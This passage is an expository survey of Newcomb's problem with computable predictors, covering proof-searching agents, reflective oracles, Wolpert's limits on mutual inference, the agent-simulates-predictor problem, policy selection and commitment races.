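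Omega and the agent can also use different methods. Oesterheld shows that programs which stop at random cooperate with several kinds of program that search for proofs. One such proof-searching program, from Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. An agent of this kind who meets the randomly stopping Omega can easily prove that if she takes one box, the box is full, because Omega either fills it immediately or copies her. She therefore takes one box. She never runs Omega, so there is no regress, and Omega can run her short proof search to the end.

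If Omega fills the box for everyone, an agent should take both boxes. PrudentBot, another program that Oesterheld considers, checks for this. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box only if it could prove both that Omega fills the box for it and that Omega leaves the box empty, with at least some probability θ, for an agent that always takes both boxes. If Omega also works by proof, the second check needs stronger axioms than Omega's. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof in it can't rule out that Omega will "prove" a falsehood about the two-boxer. PrudentBot therefore also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

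The check can be too strict. An Omega with ε = 0.01 leaves the box empty for 99% of two-boxers. An agent who requires at least 99.5% before she takes only one box will take both, and her average payoff falls from $1,000,000 to $11,000.

### Should an agent who has proved the box is full leave the $1,000?

Suppose the agent in the four-step argument has found her proof. She knows the million is in the box, and her program is about to leave $1,000 behind. By the dominance argument, she should take both boxes.

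Critch discusses the corresponding case of two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, so neither printed choice can influence the other. From a causal point of view, each would do better to print "defect". Critch thinks this reasoning is misplaced, because it would be "logically incoherent" for one of them to defect while the other cooperates. A FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does.

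The same argument shows that no agent can collect $1,001,000 from this Omega. The agent's program could be rewritten to take both boxes even after she finds the proof. But if she found it, the box would be full, so Omega would have proved that she takes only one box. That theorem would be false, because she would take both, so she never finds the proof. Omega therefore leaves the box empty, and she gets $1,000.

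This is a good reason to have the original program, or to write it for someone else. It is less clearly a reason for the act, since a follower of CDT can accept all of Critch's logic and still hold that the dominance argument applies to the act.

Her situation differs from that of an agent who learns the forecast from a leaked note, because the note may be wrong and its reader can still take one box or both. An agent who has the proof and knows Omega's program can work out that Omega has proved she will take one box. To ask what she would get by taking both, she has to suppose that something provable is false. A follower of CDT imagines changing only the act and keeps everything else the same, including the full box. Critch rejects that supposition because nothing could make it true. Proving that the box is full therefore doesn't in itself give her a reason to leave the $1,000. If she has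 a reason, it is that only agents who leave the $1,000 ever find such a proof.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Neither random stopping nor proof lets Omega predict an agent who always does the opposite of what Omega predicts. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the best possible prediction of such an agent. They imagine that every program has access to the same oracle, a device that answers certain questions in a single step. An ordinary halting oracle, which can tell whether any normal program stops, wouldn't be enough, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it.

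Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. They prove that such an oracle exists, in the mathematical sense, even for programs that query it about themselves.

Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether she takes one box with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what it answers. If the oracle always answered yes, she would always take both boxes, and if it always answered no, she would always take one, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, so that she takes one box exactly half the time. Omega asks the same question and gets an independent random answer, so it predicts her correctly half the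 time, and she averages $500,500.

An agent who conforms to the oracle's answer creates a different problem, because the oracle can consistently always answer yes, always answer no, or answer at random with equal odds. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which it does, so a conformist might get $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on which oracle she and Omega share.

Fallenstein and colleagues designed their oracle for followers of CDT, who always value taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one. The agent first rescales the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so the difference becomes about 0.001. She then builds a program that outputs "two boxes" with probability (1 + 0.001)/2, or 0.5005, and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. It is, so she takes both boxes, even though she and Omega have perfect access to each other's reasoning. Omega foresees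 this, and she gets $1,000.

In general, followers of CDT who share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. They may randomise, but only between acts that are equally good for them. Similarly, Neal holds that a participant in Newcomb's problem can rationally let chance decide only if she won't regret either result. The violator doesn't meet this condition if she cares only about money, since she would always regret leaving the $1,000.

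An Omega with a reflective oracle has to be careful about how it uses the oracle's answers. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its opponent's, and the objection that NicerBot isn't a best response to itself. Suppose Omega similarly fills the box with a probability one percentage point higher than the agent's chance of taking one box. The agent can then take both boxes 1% of the time and still be certain of the million, for an average of $1,000,010. The Omega that stops at random doesn't have this weakness, because any drop in her chance of taking one box makes the million less likely.

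No computer with a deadline can implement a reflective oracle, but researchers still use the idea. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all players access to the same oracle so that they can reason consistently about each other's strategies. Something is limit-computable if a program can approximate it with guesses that eventually stop changing. But there is no general way to tell when the guesses have stopped changing, so Omega wouldn't know when to fill the box.

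### Two devices that try to infer each other

The physicist David Wolpert has looked for limits on mutual prediction that don't depend on computing power. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he defines an "inference device" broadly enough to include computers, measuring instruments and memories. Someone sets the device up to address a question, and it later outputs yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees a correct output about whether the quantity has that value.

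Strong inference is more demanding. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every set-up B could have, A has a set-up that puts B into that state and guarantees that A correctly predicts B's answer. Strong inference devices are Wolpert's counterpart to universal Turing machines. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that no two devices can strongly infer each other, which is the result that matters when predictor and agent are equally powerful.

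A and B cannot strongly infer each other. If B strongly infers A, then B has a set-up in which its answer is guaranteed to be the opposite of A's. If A also strongly infers B, then A has a set-up that puts B into that state and guarantees that A's answer is the same as B's. The two answers would then have to be both the same and opposite.

This argument doesn't depend on how fast the devices are or which laws of physics they obey. Wolpert notes that his results would hold even for oracles, if there were any, and in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness. He also shows that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device.

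Newcomb's problem doesn't require anything so powerful. Omega has to predict one agent correctly as she is, but it doesn't need to be able to put her into any state it likes. Wolpert's theorem rules out a pair of all-purpose predictors that can each put the other into any state and predict it. The theorem allows one-way inference. It also allows two parties to predict each other correctly on a particular occasion, as the Omega and the agent who search for proofs do.

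### When simulation costs something

An Omega only as powerful as the agent may be able to simulate one who decides quickly, but doing so every time may take too much computation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies how charging a player for simulation changes what both players do. In one example, Bob can offer Alice a joint project or an unfair guessing game that he is almost sure to win, and Alice can pay to simulate him first. If simulation is free, Bob would lose 150 in the guessing game, but Alice would also use simulation to betray him in the joint project, so he would rather not play. At a price of 101, Alice gains by simulating Bob to protect herself in the guessing game, but not by simulating him to exploit the project.

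But Alice has to decide whether to simulate before she knows what Bob has picked. If she never simulates, he will always pick the guessing game, so she simulates some of the time and sometimes ends up betraying him in the project. With other payoffs, both players can prefer a price above zero at which some simulation still happens.

Newcomb's problem has a simple version of this. Suppose that Omega simulates the agent with probability *s*, and otherwise guesses, filling the box with probability *q* whoever she is. A one-boxer finds the million with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. A two-boxer finds it with probability (1 − *s*)*q* and also has her $1,000. The difference in favour of one-boxing is

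$1,000,000*s* − $1,000,

which is positive whenever *s* is greater than 0.001. Omega therefore has to simulate only slightly more than one agent in 1,000 to make one-boxing the better policy, and it makes no difference how it guesses about the rest. (This agrees with the earlier accuracy threshold of 0.5005, since an Omega that is right once in 1,000 times by simulation and otherwise guesses has exactly that average accuracy.)

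The calculation assumes that a simulation reveals what the agent will actually do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes this case from one in which simulation reveals only the probabilities of the other player's actions, as it would if that player decided by tossing a coin. In its example, Alice decides whether to trust a robot that Bob built, and she can pay to simulate it first. If the simulation would reveal what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes trusts and sometimes simulates, while Bob sometimes builds a robot that cooperates and sometimes one that defects.

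If Bob wants Alice to trust him, he might make his robot easier to understand, or even pay part of the cost of analysing it. If Omega assumes two-boxing whenever it runs out of time, an agent who means to take one box has the same incentive to be easy to analyse. She can decide in a few steps and keep her program short, so that Omega finishes predicting her in time.

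## Why can extra computing power leave the agent poorer?

Suppose an agent who would take one box gets a much faster computer, while Omega keeps its old one. She can now run Omega's program to the end and learn the forecast before she chooses. In 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which this ability costs her $999,000. Vladimir Slepnev published the problem the following year under the name "agent simulates predictor" (ASP).

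Drescher's Omega is too weak to simulate the agent. It relies on a general understanding of how she makes decisions and how much she can compute. She follows UDT and can simulate Omega in full detail. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. She runs Omega's program and learns the forecast. Whatever it is, she now gives it probability 1, and that probability stays the same whichever act she considers.
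2. Since she treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, she values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.
3. Omega can't carry out her calculation, but it can work through steps 1 and 2 in general terms. It concludes that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
4. Her simulation shows Omega reaching this conclusion. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Only the agent simulates anyone here, so there is no regress. Omega predicts her correctly because it knows what she will do with the forecast, whatever the forecast turns out to be. If she had the same decision theory and a slower computer, she would know only that Omega understands her well. She would take one box, Omega would expect this, and she would get $1,000,000. (A follower of CDT gets $1,000 with either computer.)

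UDT fails in ASP because the agent calculates Omega's forecast instead of observing it. UDT's followers choose a plan in advance for every possible observation, so if someone leaked the forecast to the agent, she could compare the four ways of responding to it and choose the one that Omega rewards. But the forms of UDT that its proponents have written down are updateless about observations and take the results of calculations as given. They also have no rule for when to stop thinking, so an agent with enough computing time will eventually work out what Omega does.

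### Agents that search for proofs

Drescher's argument is informal, and real programs might not behave as he describes. Researchers have checked this with agents that choose by proving theorems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one such agent. Her program contains a description of the world, a list of possible policies, and a list of possible outcomes sorted from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, she looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that one of her policies would lead to it. If she finds none, she moves on to the next outcome. She adopts the first policy for which she finds such a proof.

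This agent doesn't need to be told that Omega is predicting her. Omega's program is part of the world, so a proof about the whole world covers any connection between her choice and Omega's forecast.

The method has a weakness, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "low". Because it never outputs "medium", one can prove that if it outputs "medium", it gets the best possible result. Someone using the method to choose a policy for this program might therefore recommend "medium" even if "high" would be better.

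An agent who chooses her own policy this way avoids the mistake as long as PA is consistent. If PA could prove that she won't adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome. She would adopt the policy on finding that second proof. PA could then prove that she adopts it, which would make PA inconsistent.

However, Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak to supply the proofs she needs if others, such as an Omega that works by proof, are searching for proofs about what she will do.

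### LaVictoire's two cases

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire worked out two cases in which both Omega and the agent search for proofs. One of them uses PA and the other uses ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory. One can search only proofs up to a certain length, and the other has no limit. (The party with no limit may need a halting oracle, since a search for a proof that doesn't exist would otherwise never end.)

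Omega looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that she takes both, and stops at the first one it finds. It fills the opaque box if it proves that she takes one box, and leaves it empty if it proves that she takes both or finds no proof. The agent first looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,001,000, then does the same for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn. She performs the act in the first proof she finds, or takes both boxes if she finds none.

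Both cases depend on the same lemma. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it stops within some number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of the following statement:

The program outputs 1 if and only if PA can prove that it outputs 1.

The "if" part holds because ZFC can prove that whatever PA proves about such programs is true. The "only if" part holds because the program stops, so PA can prove the program's output by writing out the whole run. After a trillion steps, a program may have a trillion symbols in memory, so a proof that records the memory at every step could need about 10²⁴ symbols. But ZFC only has to prove that such a PA proof exists, without writing it out, and the length of the ZFC proof grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

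In the first case, the agent has ZFC and a limited search, while Omega has PA and an unlimited one.

1. The agent has a finite number of proofs to check, so she is certain to stop. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that she takes one box if and only if PA proves that she does. It follows that Omega fills the box if and only if she takes one box.
2. She looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,001,000. If ZFC is consistent, there isn't one. If she found one, she would perform that act, Omega would foresee it, and she would get a different amount. ZFC could verify this and would contradict itself.
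3. She looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,000,000. By step 1, taking one box does, and she finds the proof if her limit is high enough. She takes one box.
4. PA can prove this by writing out her run. Omega keeps searching until it finds a proof, fills the box, and she gets $1,000,000.

In the second case, Omega and the agent swap resources, so Omega now has ZFC and a limited search, and the agent has PA and an unlimited search.

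1. Omega is now certain to stop, so the lemma applies to Omega. Whether it fills the box or leaves it empty, PA can prove which it does, and ZFC has a short proof of this fact.
2. Suppose Omega fills the box. The agent can then prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so she takes both.
3. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. She finds no proof that she can get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, but she does find a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. She takes both again.
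4. ZFC has short proofs of steps 2 and 3, so Omega can prove that she takes both boxes whatever it does. It leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000.

Omega needs ZFC in the second and third steps to rule out the agent finding a false proof in favour of taking one box. PA isn't strong enough for this, just as it isn't strong enough for PrudentBot's second check.

The second case confirms Drescher's reasoning for a fully specified pair of programs. Omega proves what the agent will do without running her and before it knows its own forecast.

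Omega is weak in this case only compared with the agent, though. Suppose it searches by brute force through proofs of up to 100 bits, far too short for any real theorem about her. It would still have to check about 2.5 × 10³⁰ texts, and she would have to be able to prove the search's result. In Drescher's informal version, Omega presumably finds its argument the way a person would, which takes much less work.

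LaVictoire also described a version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, that replaces the limited search with a halting oracle and the unlimited search with a second-level oracle. The second-level oracle can answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. The lemma still holds in a suitable form, and both results are unchanged.

### More search and stronger axioms

In both of LaVictoire's cases, one side has more search and the other has stronger axioms, so neither is more powerful overall. The agent could also have both advantages or neither, and the same kind of reasoning gives her payoff in those cases.

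| The agent's advantage over Omega | Agent | Omega | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms only | ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | $1,000,000 |
| More search only | PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | $1,000 |
| Both | ZFC, unlimited search | PA, limited search | $1,000 |
| Neither | PA, limited search | ZFC, unlimited search | $1,000 |

With both advantages, the agent can always find out whether the box is full. Omega would fill it only after proving in PA that she takes one box, but she would take both if she knew it was full. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so Omega never finds such a proof and leaves the box empty.

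With neither advantage, she can't run Omega or prove that it is reliable. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so she can't rule out that Omega will find a false proof that she takes both boxes before it finds the true proof that she takes one. She therefore finds no proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. She finds no proof in favour of either act, so she takes both boxes by default, and Omega foresees this.

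More search lets the agent learn what Omega forecast, whereas stronger axioms let her know that Omega will be right about her, but not what it will forecast. Only knowing that Omega will be right gives her a reason to take one box, because it links the contents of the box to her choice. Once she has learned the forecast, that link no longer affects her decision, since she can prove what is in the box without considering what she will do.

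This also explains why an agent built like FairBot doesn't have this problem. She takes one box once she has proved that the box is full, whereas LaVictoire's agent looks for the largest payoff and would then take both.

### A weaker player who gets nine dollars out of ten

Drescher based ASP on versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai, who devised UDT, and others had discussed. Dai thinks these problems capture something about real-world bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which the agent's predictive power again leaves her worse off.

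Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is an agent who follows UDT and can simulate the human completely.

The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but has heard that the agent is a very good predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which is then the agent's best option. The agent does so and gets $1, while the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human has a kind of "epistemic high ground" because the human can't predict the agent in detail.

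The human plays Omega's role here, having little computing power but knowing correctly, in general terms, how the agent will respond. Two players who couldn't predict each other might well settle on $5 each, in which case being able to simulate the human costs the agent $4.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game to the numbers 0 to 3. The real choice is between writing 1 and writing 2. Writing 1 earns $1 whether the other player writes 1 or 2. Writing 2 earns $2 if the other player writes 1, and nothing if the other player also writes 2.

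Suppose the stronger player predicts the weaker one correctly with probability *p*, and writes 1 when she expects a 2 and 2 when she expects a 1. The weaker player then gets an average of $2*p* by writing 2 and a certain $1 by writing 1, so writing 2 is better whenever *p* is above one half. The stronger player's ability to predict can therefore work against her even when it is far from perfect. If she is right 60% of the time, for example, the weaker player gets an average of $1.20 by writing 2.

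Several readers discussing this smaller game pointed out that it resembles Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can foresee that the other won't swerve has to swerve. One reader said that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent. Another replied that a rock can't win anything because it has no preferences, but a driver with slow reactions or poor judgement would have the same advantage.

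Others compared the human's move to a binding commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up some of her options. A player who writes 9, shows it to the other player and leaves the room will get $9 from anyone who prefers $1 to nothing, without anyone having to predict anything. The comparison seems right, because although the human in the original game shows nobody the number, the agent learns it just as reliably by simulating the human. Her computing power gives her opponent a way to commit, but she can't commit in the same way because the human can't simulate her.

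The human can safely write 9 only because the agent is known to make the best reply to whatever she predicts. If the human knew that she would write 5 regardless, the human's best choice would be 5. The proof-searching agent that Soares and Fallenstein define doesn't write 5 regardless, because she can prove that the human writes 9, and from this that writing 1 gets her $1 and writing 5 gets her nothing. One might expect an updateless agent to write 5 anyway, since a reputation for refusing unfair splits would be worth more to her than the occasional dollar, and many people who work on these theories agree that an ideal agent should reason this way.

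### Objections to the set-up

ASP is consistent, since Omega forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and she does. Some readers of Slepnev's post thought that it contradicts itself, because Omega's forecast is supposed to depend on what the agent will do, yet she treats it as independent of her choice. Her reasoning is questionable because it ignores this dependence, which is real.

Drescher's Omega makes its forecast by reasoning about this particular agent, and it would have filled the box for an agent it could see would take only one. This answers a related complaint, that Omega might as well be a sign that reads "two boxes", in which case the agent is right to take both. A sign would give the same forecast for everyone.

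Another objection is that ASP doesn't specify what Omega does if it finds no proof either way. In LaVictoire's version, Omega then leaves the box empty. This rule makes no difference in his second case, because Omega finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes.

The rule does matter if Omega's axioms are too weak to prove what the agent will do. She can still run Omega, and she takes both boxes whatever she learns. Like an agent who keeps running until a matched Omega is out of time, she gets $1,000 if Omega assumes two-boxing and $1,001,000 if it assumes one-boxing. Extra computing power therefore doesn't always make an agent poorer, but it does when Omega either works out what she will do with it or assumes two-boxing when it can't.

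This leads to the complaint that Omega's stronger axioms give it an unfair advantage. In the second case, Omega can prove that the agent's axioms are sound, but the agent can't prove the same about Omega's. They can't both have this ability. It follows from Gödel's work that if two consistent systems of this kind could each prove the other's consistency, each could also prove its own, which no such system can do. If neither has the ability, Omega can't prove what the agent will do, and the agent's payoff again depends on Omega's default.

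So the objection is right that the second case needs this asymmetry. But the asymmetry isn't an arbitrary handicap, because it represents the general understanding that Drescher gave Omega. People often know that a careful reasoner won't talk herself into a falsehood, even when they couldn't follow her reasoning. The human in the bargaining game relies on the same kind of knowledge. (*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* raises a separate doubt, which is whether an agent's payoff should depend on how she reaches her choice.)

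One could also accept the set-up and argue that the agent in the second case is right to take both boxes. She can't prove that Omega's axioms are consistent, so she has no proof that its forecasts are reliable. But she does have a proof that the box is empty, so from her point of view, taking only that box would leave her with nothing.

The difficulty with this defence is that she can prove only one of two true statements about taking one box. Because she takes both boxes, "if I take one box, I get $0" and "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" are both true in the logician's sense, since the "if" part of each is false. If she could prove both statements, or neither, she would know that she couldn't use her proofs to predict what she would get by taking one box. But she can prove only the first, so it looks to her like an ordinary fact about the consequences of her choice. The second is closer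 to what matters to someone designing an agent, because Omega fills the box for agents that it can prove will take only one.

The defence justifies her act, given what she knows when she chooses. But her extra computing power still leaves her $999,000 poorer than the agent in LaVictoire's first case, who chooses without knowing what is in the box.

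## Can a powerful agent stay predictable to a weaker predictor?

An agent with a fast computer can choose to stop running it early. In ASP she gets only $1,000 because she works out the forecast before choosing, and Omega knows that she will. If she instead settled on one box after a short piece of reasoning, even a weak Omega might be able to follow that reasoning and fill the box. Vladimir Nesov proposed an agent of this kind in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012).

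It is hard for the agent to know when to stop deliberating. A designer could write "take one box at once" into the agent's program, but the agent would then also miss out on $1,000 when she met an Omega that fills the opaque box for everybody. She has to work out for herself, early in her deliberation, that an early choice pays.

### Keeping the forecast from herself

Nesov started from a trick for agents that search for proofs about their own choices. If such an agent proves that she won't take one box, she can then prove anything about what would happen if she did. To avoid this, she first spends a fixed number of steps looking for a proof of what she will choose, and if she finds one, she does the opposite. If her axioms prove only truths, she never finds one, because a proof that she takes one box, for example, would make her take both. Nesov calls this the diagonal step, and it guarantees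 that she won't know her choice before she makes it.

In ASP, he applies the step to Omega's forecast. Omega tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and forecasts two-boxing if it finds no proof. The agent spends her first M steps looking for a proof that Omega forecasts one-boxing, and takes both boxes if she finds one. Omega would then have proved a falsehood, so if its reasoning is sound, she can't learn within M steps that the million is there. She may still prove that *if* she takes one box, Omega fills it. That proof is enough for her to prefer one box, and she chooses as soon as she has it. She is using the duplicate-and-violate strategy to stay ignorant of the forecast, rather than to make it wrong.

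Wei Dai objected that an agent who checks all proofs up to some length will eventually find the one that writes out Omega's run. If Omega forecasts one-boxing, she will then learn this, and the diagonal step can't prevent it without changing the forecast. Nesov answered that she stops before reaching that proof, because M is very small compared with what she could do. If Omega's calculation takes a billion steps, she might stop after a million.

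Dai also asked how the agent would recognise which parts of the world are predictors. Nesov suggested that the agent might treat every event this way, keeping it unpredictable in itself but predictable given her choice. He thought this might be what it means to control an event. He left open the problem of proving that Omega and the agent would both arrive at one box, so his solution to ASP is only a sketch.

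### The limited predictor problem

Slepnev's limited predictor problem (LPP), also from 2012, makes the time limit exact. Omega runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if she hasn't finished, so she gets the million only if she takes one box within N steps. Slepnev wanted a general-purpose agent that could do this in time. She gets the program for the whole situation, including Omega and the payoffs, but no advice about Omega, and she searches for proofs about what each act would earn her.

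The problem is easy for an agent with a halting oracle. She uses it to answer every hard question in one step, so her running time is short and she can prove that it is. If N exceeds her running time, she can use the oracle to confirm that Omega will predict her correctly, and she takes one box. Omega must be able to run her program, including the oracle calls, so it needs the same oracle.

Without an oracle, she fails for most values of N, however large. Suppose N is algorithmically random, meaning that no program much shorter than N itself can generate it. Then:

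1. Omega's program has to contain N, so it is more than log₂ N bits long.
2. A proof about her payoff has to quote the program it is about, so the proof is also longer than log₂ N bits.
3. There are about N different strings of log₂ N bits. If she searches all strings in order of length, she uses more than N steps before she reaches the first one long enough to be the proof.
4. Omega has stopped by then and assumed two-boxing.

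More time doesn't help the agent, because each doubling of N adds a bit to the proof, which doubles the time needed to search for it. Slepnev had expected to write a program that succeeded for every N above some bound before noticing this obstacle. But the obstacle depends on the agent searching blindly. Reading N takes only about log₂ N steps, and a person who read Omega's program would see within minutes that choosing one box quickly earns the million.

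Slepnev's agent can succeed if N is enormous but has a short description, such as a tower of exponents. In that case, the agent looks for proofs of statements like "if I take one box and finish in fewer than g(L) steps, I get $1,000,000", where L is the length of the proofs it finds and g(L) is a limit on its total running time if it finds proofs of that length. One reader asked whether the agent needs to mention its running time, since that is implicit in any proof about Omega. Slepnev replied that without the assumption the agent might not find a proof, because it would have to prove the limit rather than assume it.

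Once she has a proof for each act, she performs a diagonal step. She searches all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10ᴸ, and if one proves that she won't perform some act, she performs it. This protects her from misleading proofs. If she had first found a proof that taking one box leads to $0, the longer search would also find the correct proof that it leads to $1,000,000. Together, the two would prove that she doesn't take one box. She would then take one box, so her axioms would have proved something false, which can't happen if they are sound.

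The protection takes an enormous amount of computation. If L is 1,000 bits, she has to check something like 2 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. An N of 10^(10^(10^4)) is more than enough and takes only a dozen characters to write down, but no physical computer could run for that long, so Slepnev's result shows only what is possible in principle.

He concluded from it that, more generally, a program can reason about how its payoff depends on both its output and its running time, then choose both. It could decide to waste time, or to run for an even number of clock cycles. The LPP is a mild case because finishing sooner with the same answer never lowers the payoff, though it could if Omega assumed one-boxing at the deadline.

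### Choosing a policy after little thought

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski replaced the search for proofs with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market where simple programs trade shares that pay out if a statement is true, and the price of a share is the statement's probability.

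An agent with time for *n* stages of this market could run all of them and then take the act with the highest expected payoff. In ASP she would know the forecast by then and take both boxes. Demski's agent instead pauses at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), and uses her probabilities at that point to choose a policy, a rule for turning her final probabilities into an act. Then she runs the remaining stages and follows the policy.

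Suppose she has time for a million stages, Omega has time for 1,000, and *f*(*n*) is log₂ *n*, so she chooses her policy after 20 stages. At that point she can't tell what Omega will predict, but she can expect its prediction to depend on the policy she picks. Omega can repeat those 20 stages and see that she picked one-boxing. She later works out that the box is full, but she still follows her policy, takes only that box, and gets $1,000,000.

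She can adjust how often she takes one box to suit Omega's rule. If Omega fills the box whenever it estimates the chance of one-boxing at 95% or more, she can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to its estimate, she earns the most by taking one box every time.

Omega can therefore be far weaker than the agent, as long as it can follow the part of her that chooses the policy. But *f* then has to suit Omega. If Omega had time for only 10 stages, it couldn't repeat her 20, and she might already know its forecast when she chose.

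Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" because nothing in it determines *f*. The agent should choose late enough to have sensible probabilities but early enough not to know the forecast, and there may be no such moment. His results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. A slower-growing *f* handles weaker predictors, but the agent then makes foolish choices for longer before the guarantees apply.

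Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer, in which the agent decides at a still earlier stage how to use the stage that chooses the policy. Martín Soto, who had tried something similar, replied that this only moves the difficulty. Each added layer better protects the agent from learning too much, but leaves more of the decision to a stage with too little information. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because an agent would need to know in advance which information she will wish she had ignored. That seems right, although a designer who knew roughly how strong the likely predictors were could still choose a reasonable *f*.

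Policy selection also has a problem that no choice of *f* fixes. Demski's agent occasionally picks a policy at random to find out what the alternatives are worth. Suppose a troll blows up a bridge if, and only if, she crosses it as part of such an experiment. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and being blown up is worth 0. If she could prove that crossing gets her 0, she would cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would get her 0. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. She stays put for good, although she could have crossed safely. A smaller *f* delays this proof, but *f*(*n*) eventually grows large enough for her to find it. Demski said that he hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it works.

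### Testing what other agents would get

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), by the pseudonymous Diffractor, describes a different way to reach one-boxing. The agent faces a long series of rounds and learns her payoff after each. She has a short list of simple strategies, such as "always take one box", and a list of hypotheses called embedders. An embedder is a function that takes an agent's program and returns the payoff that agent would get. In each round she does the following:

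1. She works out what each embedder implies about her own payoff, and discards it if the answer differs too much from what she really expects to get. The permitted difference shrinks over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, she estimates the payoff of the strategy that does best in it.
3. She picks the embedder with the highest such payoff and plays its best strategy.

According to one embedder, for example, the box is full whatever anyone does, so two-boxing would earn $1,001,000. If the agent two-boxes and gets only $1,000, the embedder's estimate is wrong by $1,000,000, and it is less likely to pass the first step next time.

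In ASP, the true embedder assigns $1,000,000 to the program "always take one box" and $1,000 to "always take both", because even a very weak Omega can predict a program that does the same thing every time. If the agent learns to rely on this embedder, she copies the one-box program, and Omega comes to expect her to take one box.

An agent who learns by trial and error may do worse. Suppose she usually takes one box but experiments with two-boxing in a few rounds that Omega is too weak to foresee. The box is full in those rounds, so she gets $1,001,000 and concludes that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. She two-boxes more and more often, Omega adjusts, and she ends up with $1,000 a round. The embedder method doesn't need experiments, so it avoids this problem.

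In exchange, the agent can consider only finitely many embedders. Diffractor imagines an agent with a button and an endless list of hypotheses, each saying that the button will give her a certain number of electric shocks and then reward her forever. However many shocks she has had, some hypothesis still predicts that the rewards will start with the next press, so she keeps pressing. The method also treats each round separately and doesn't plan sequences of choices. It is unproved whether the method always does as well as the best strategy on her list, even if only well-behaved embedders are allowed. Diffractor tried and failed to find either a proof or a counterexample.

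### When both sides commit early

Committing early is safe in Newcomb's problem because Omega has no money at stake and wants only to predict correctly. It is riskier against someone with their own interests. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences, so they give in to a credible threat no matter how it arose. Whoever commits first can dictate terms to such an agent, as when a driver in a game of Chicken throws her steering wheel out of the window. Both sides therefore want to commit as soon as possible, and an updateless agent in effect makes many commitments at once.

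An agent moves second, in this sense, if she already knows the other's commitment when she makes her own choice, even if she chooses earlier in time. A predictor can learn of a commitment before it is made, so thinking more can make an agent move second. In the bargaining game, for example, the agent foresees that the human will write 9 and so writes 1.

If that agent had chosen her number before simulating the human, she could have settled on 5 and got an even split from a human who knew this. But she might also have settled on 9, by the same reasoning as the human, and both would have got nothing. Even 5 gets her nothing if the human has already written 9. Choosing early helps only if the other side takes the choice into account, and at that point she knows little about whether it will.

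Kokotajlo gives an example in which both sides mean well. Two artificial agents each resolve, after a little game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. Each counts it as bullying to demand more than a formula for fair division allows, but their formulas differ slightly. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to avoid this, because although they have a reason to think longer, they also gain an advantage by committing first, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. He adds that he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

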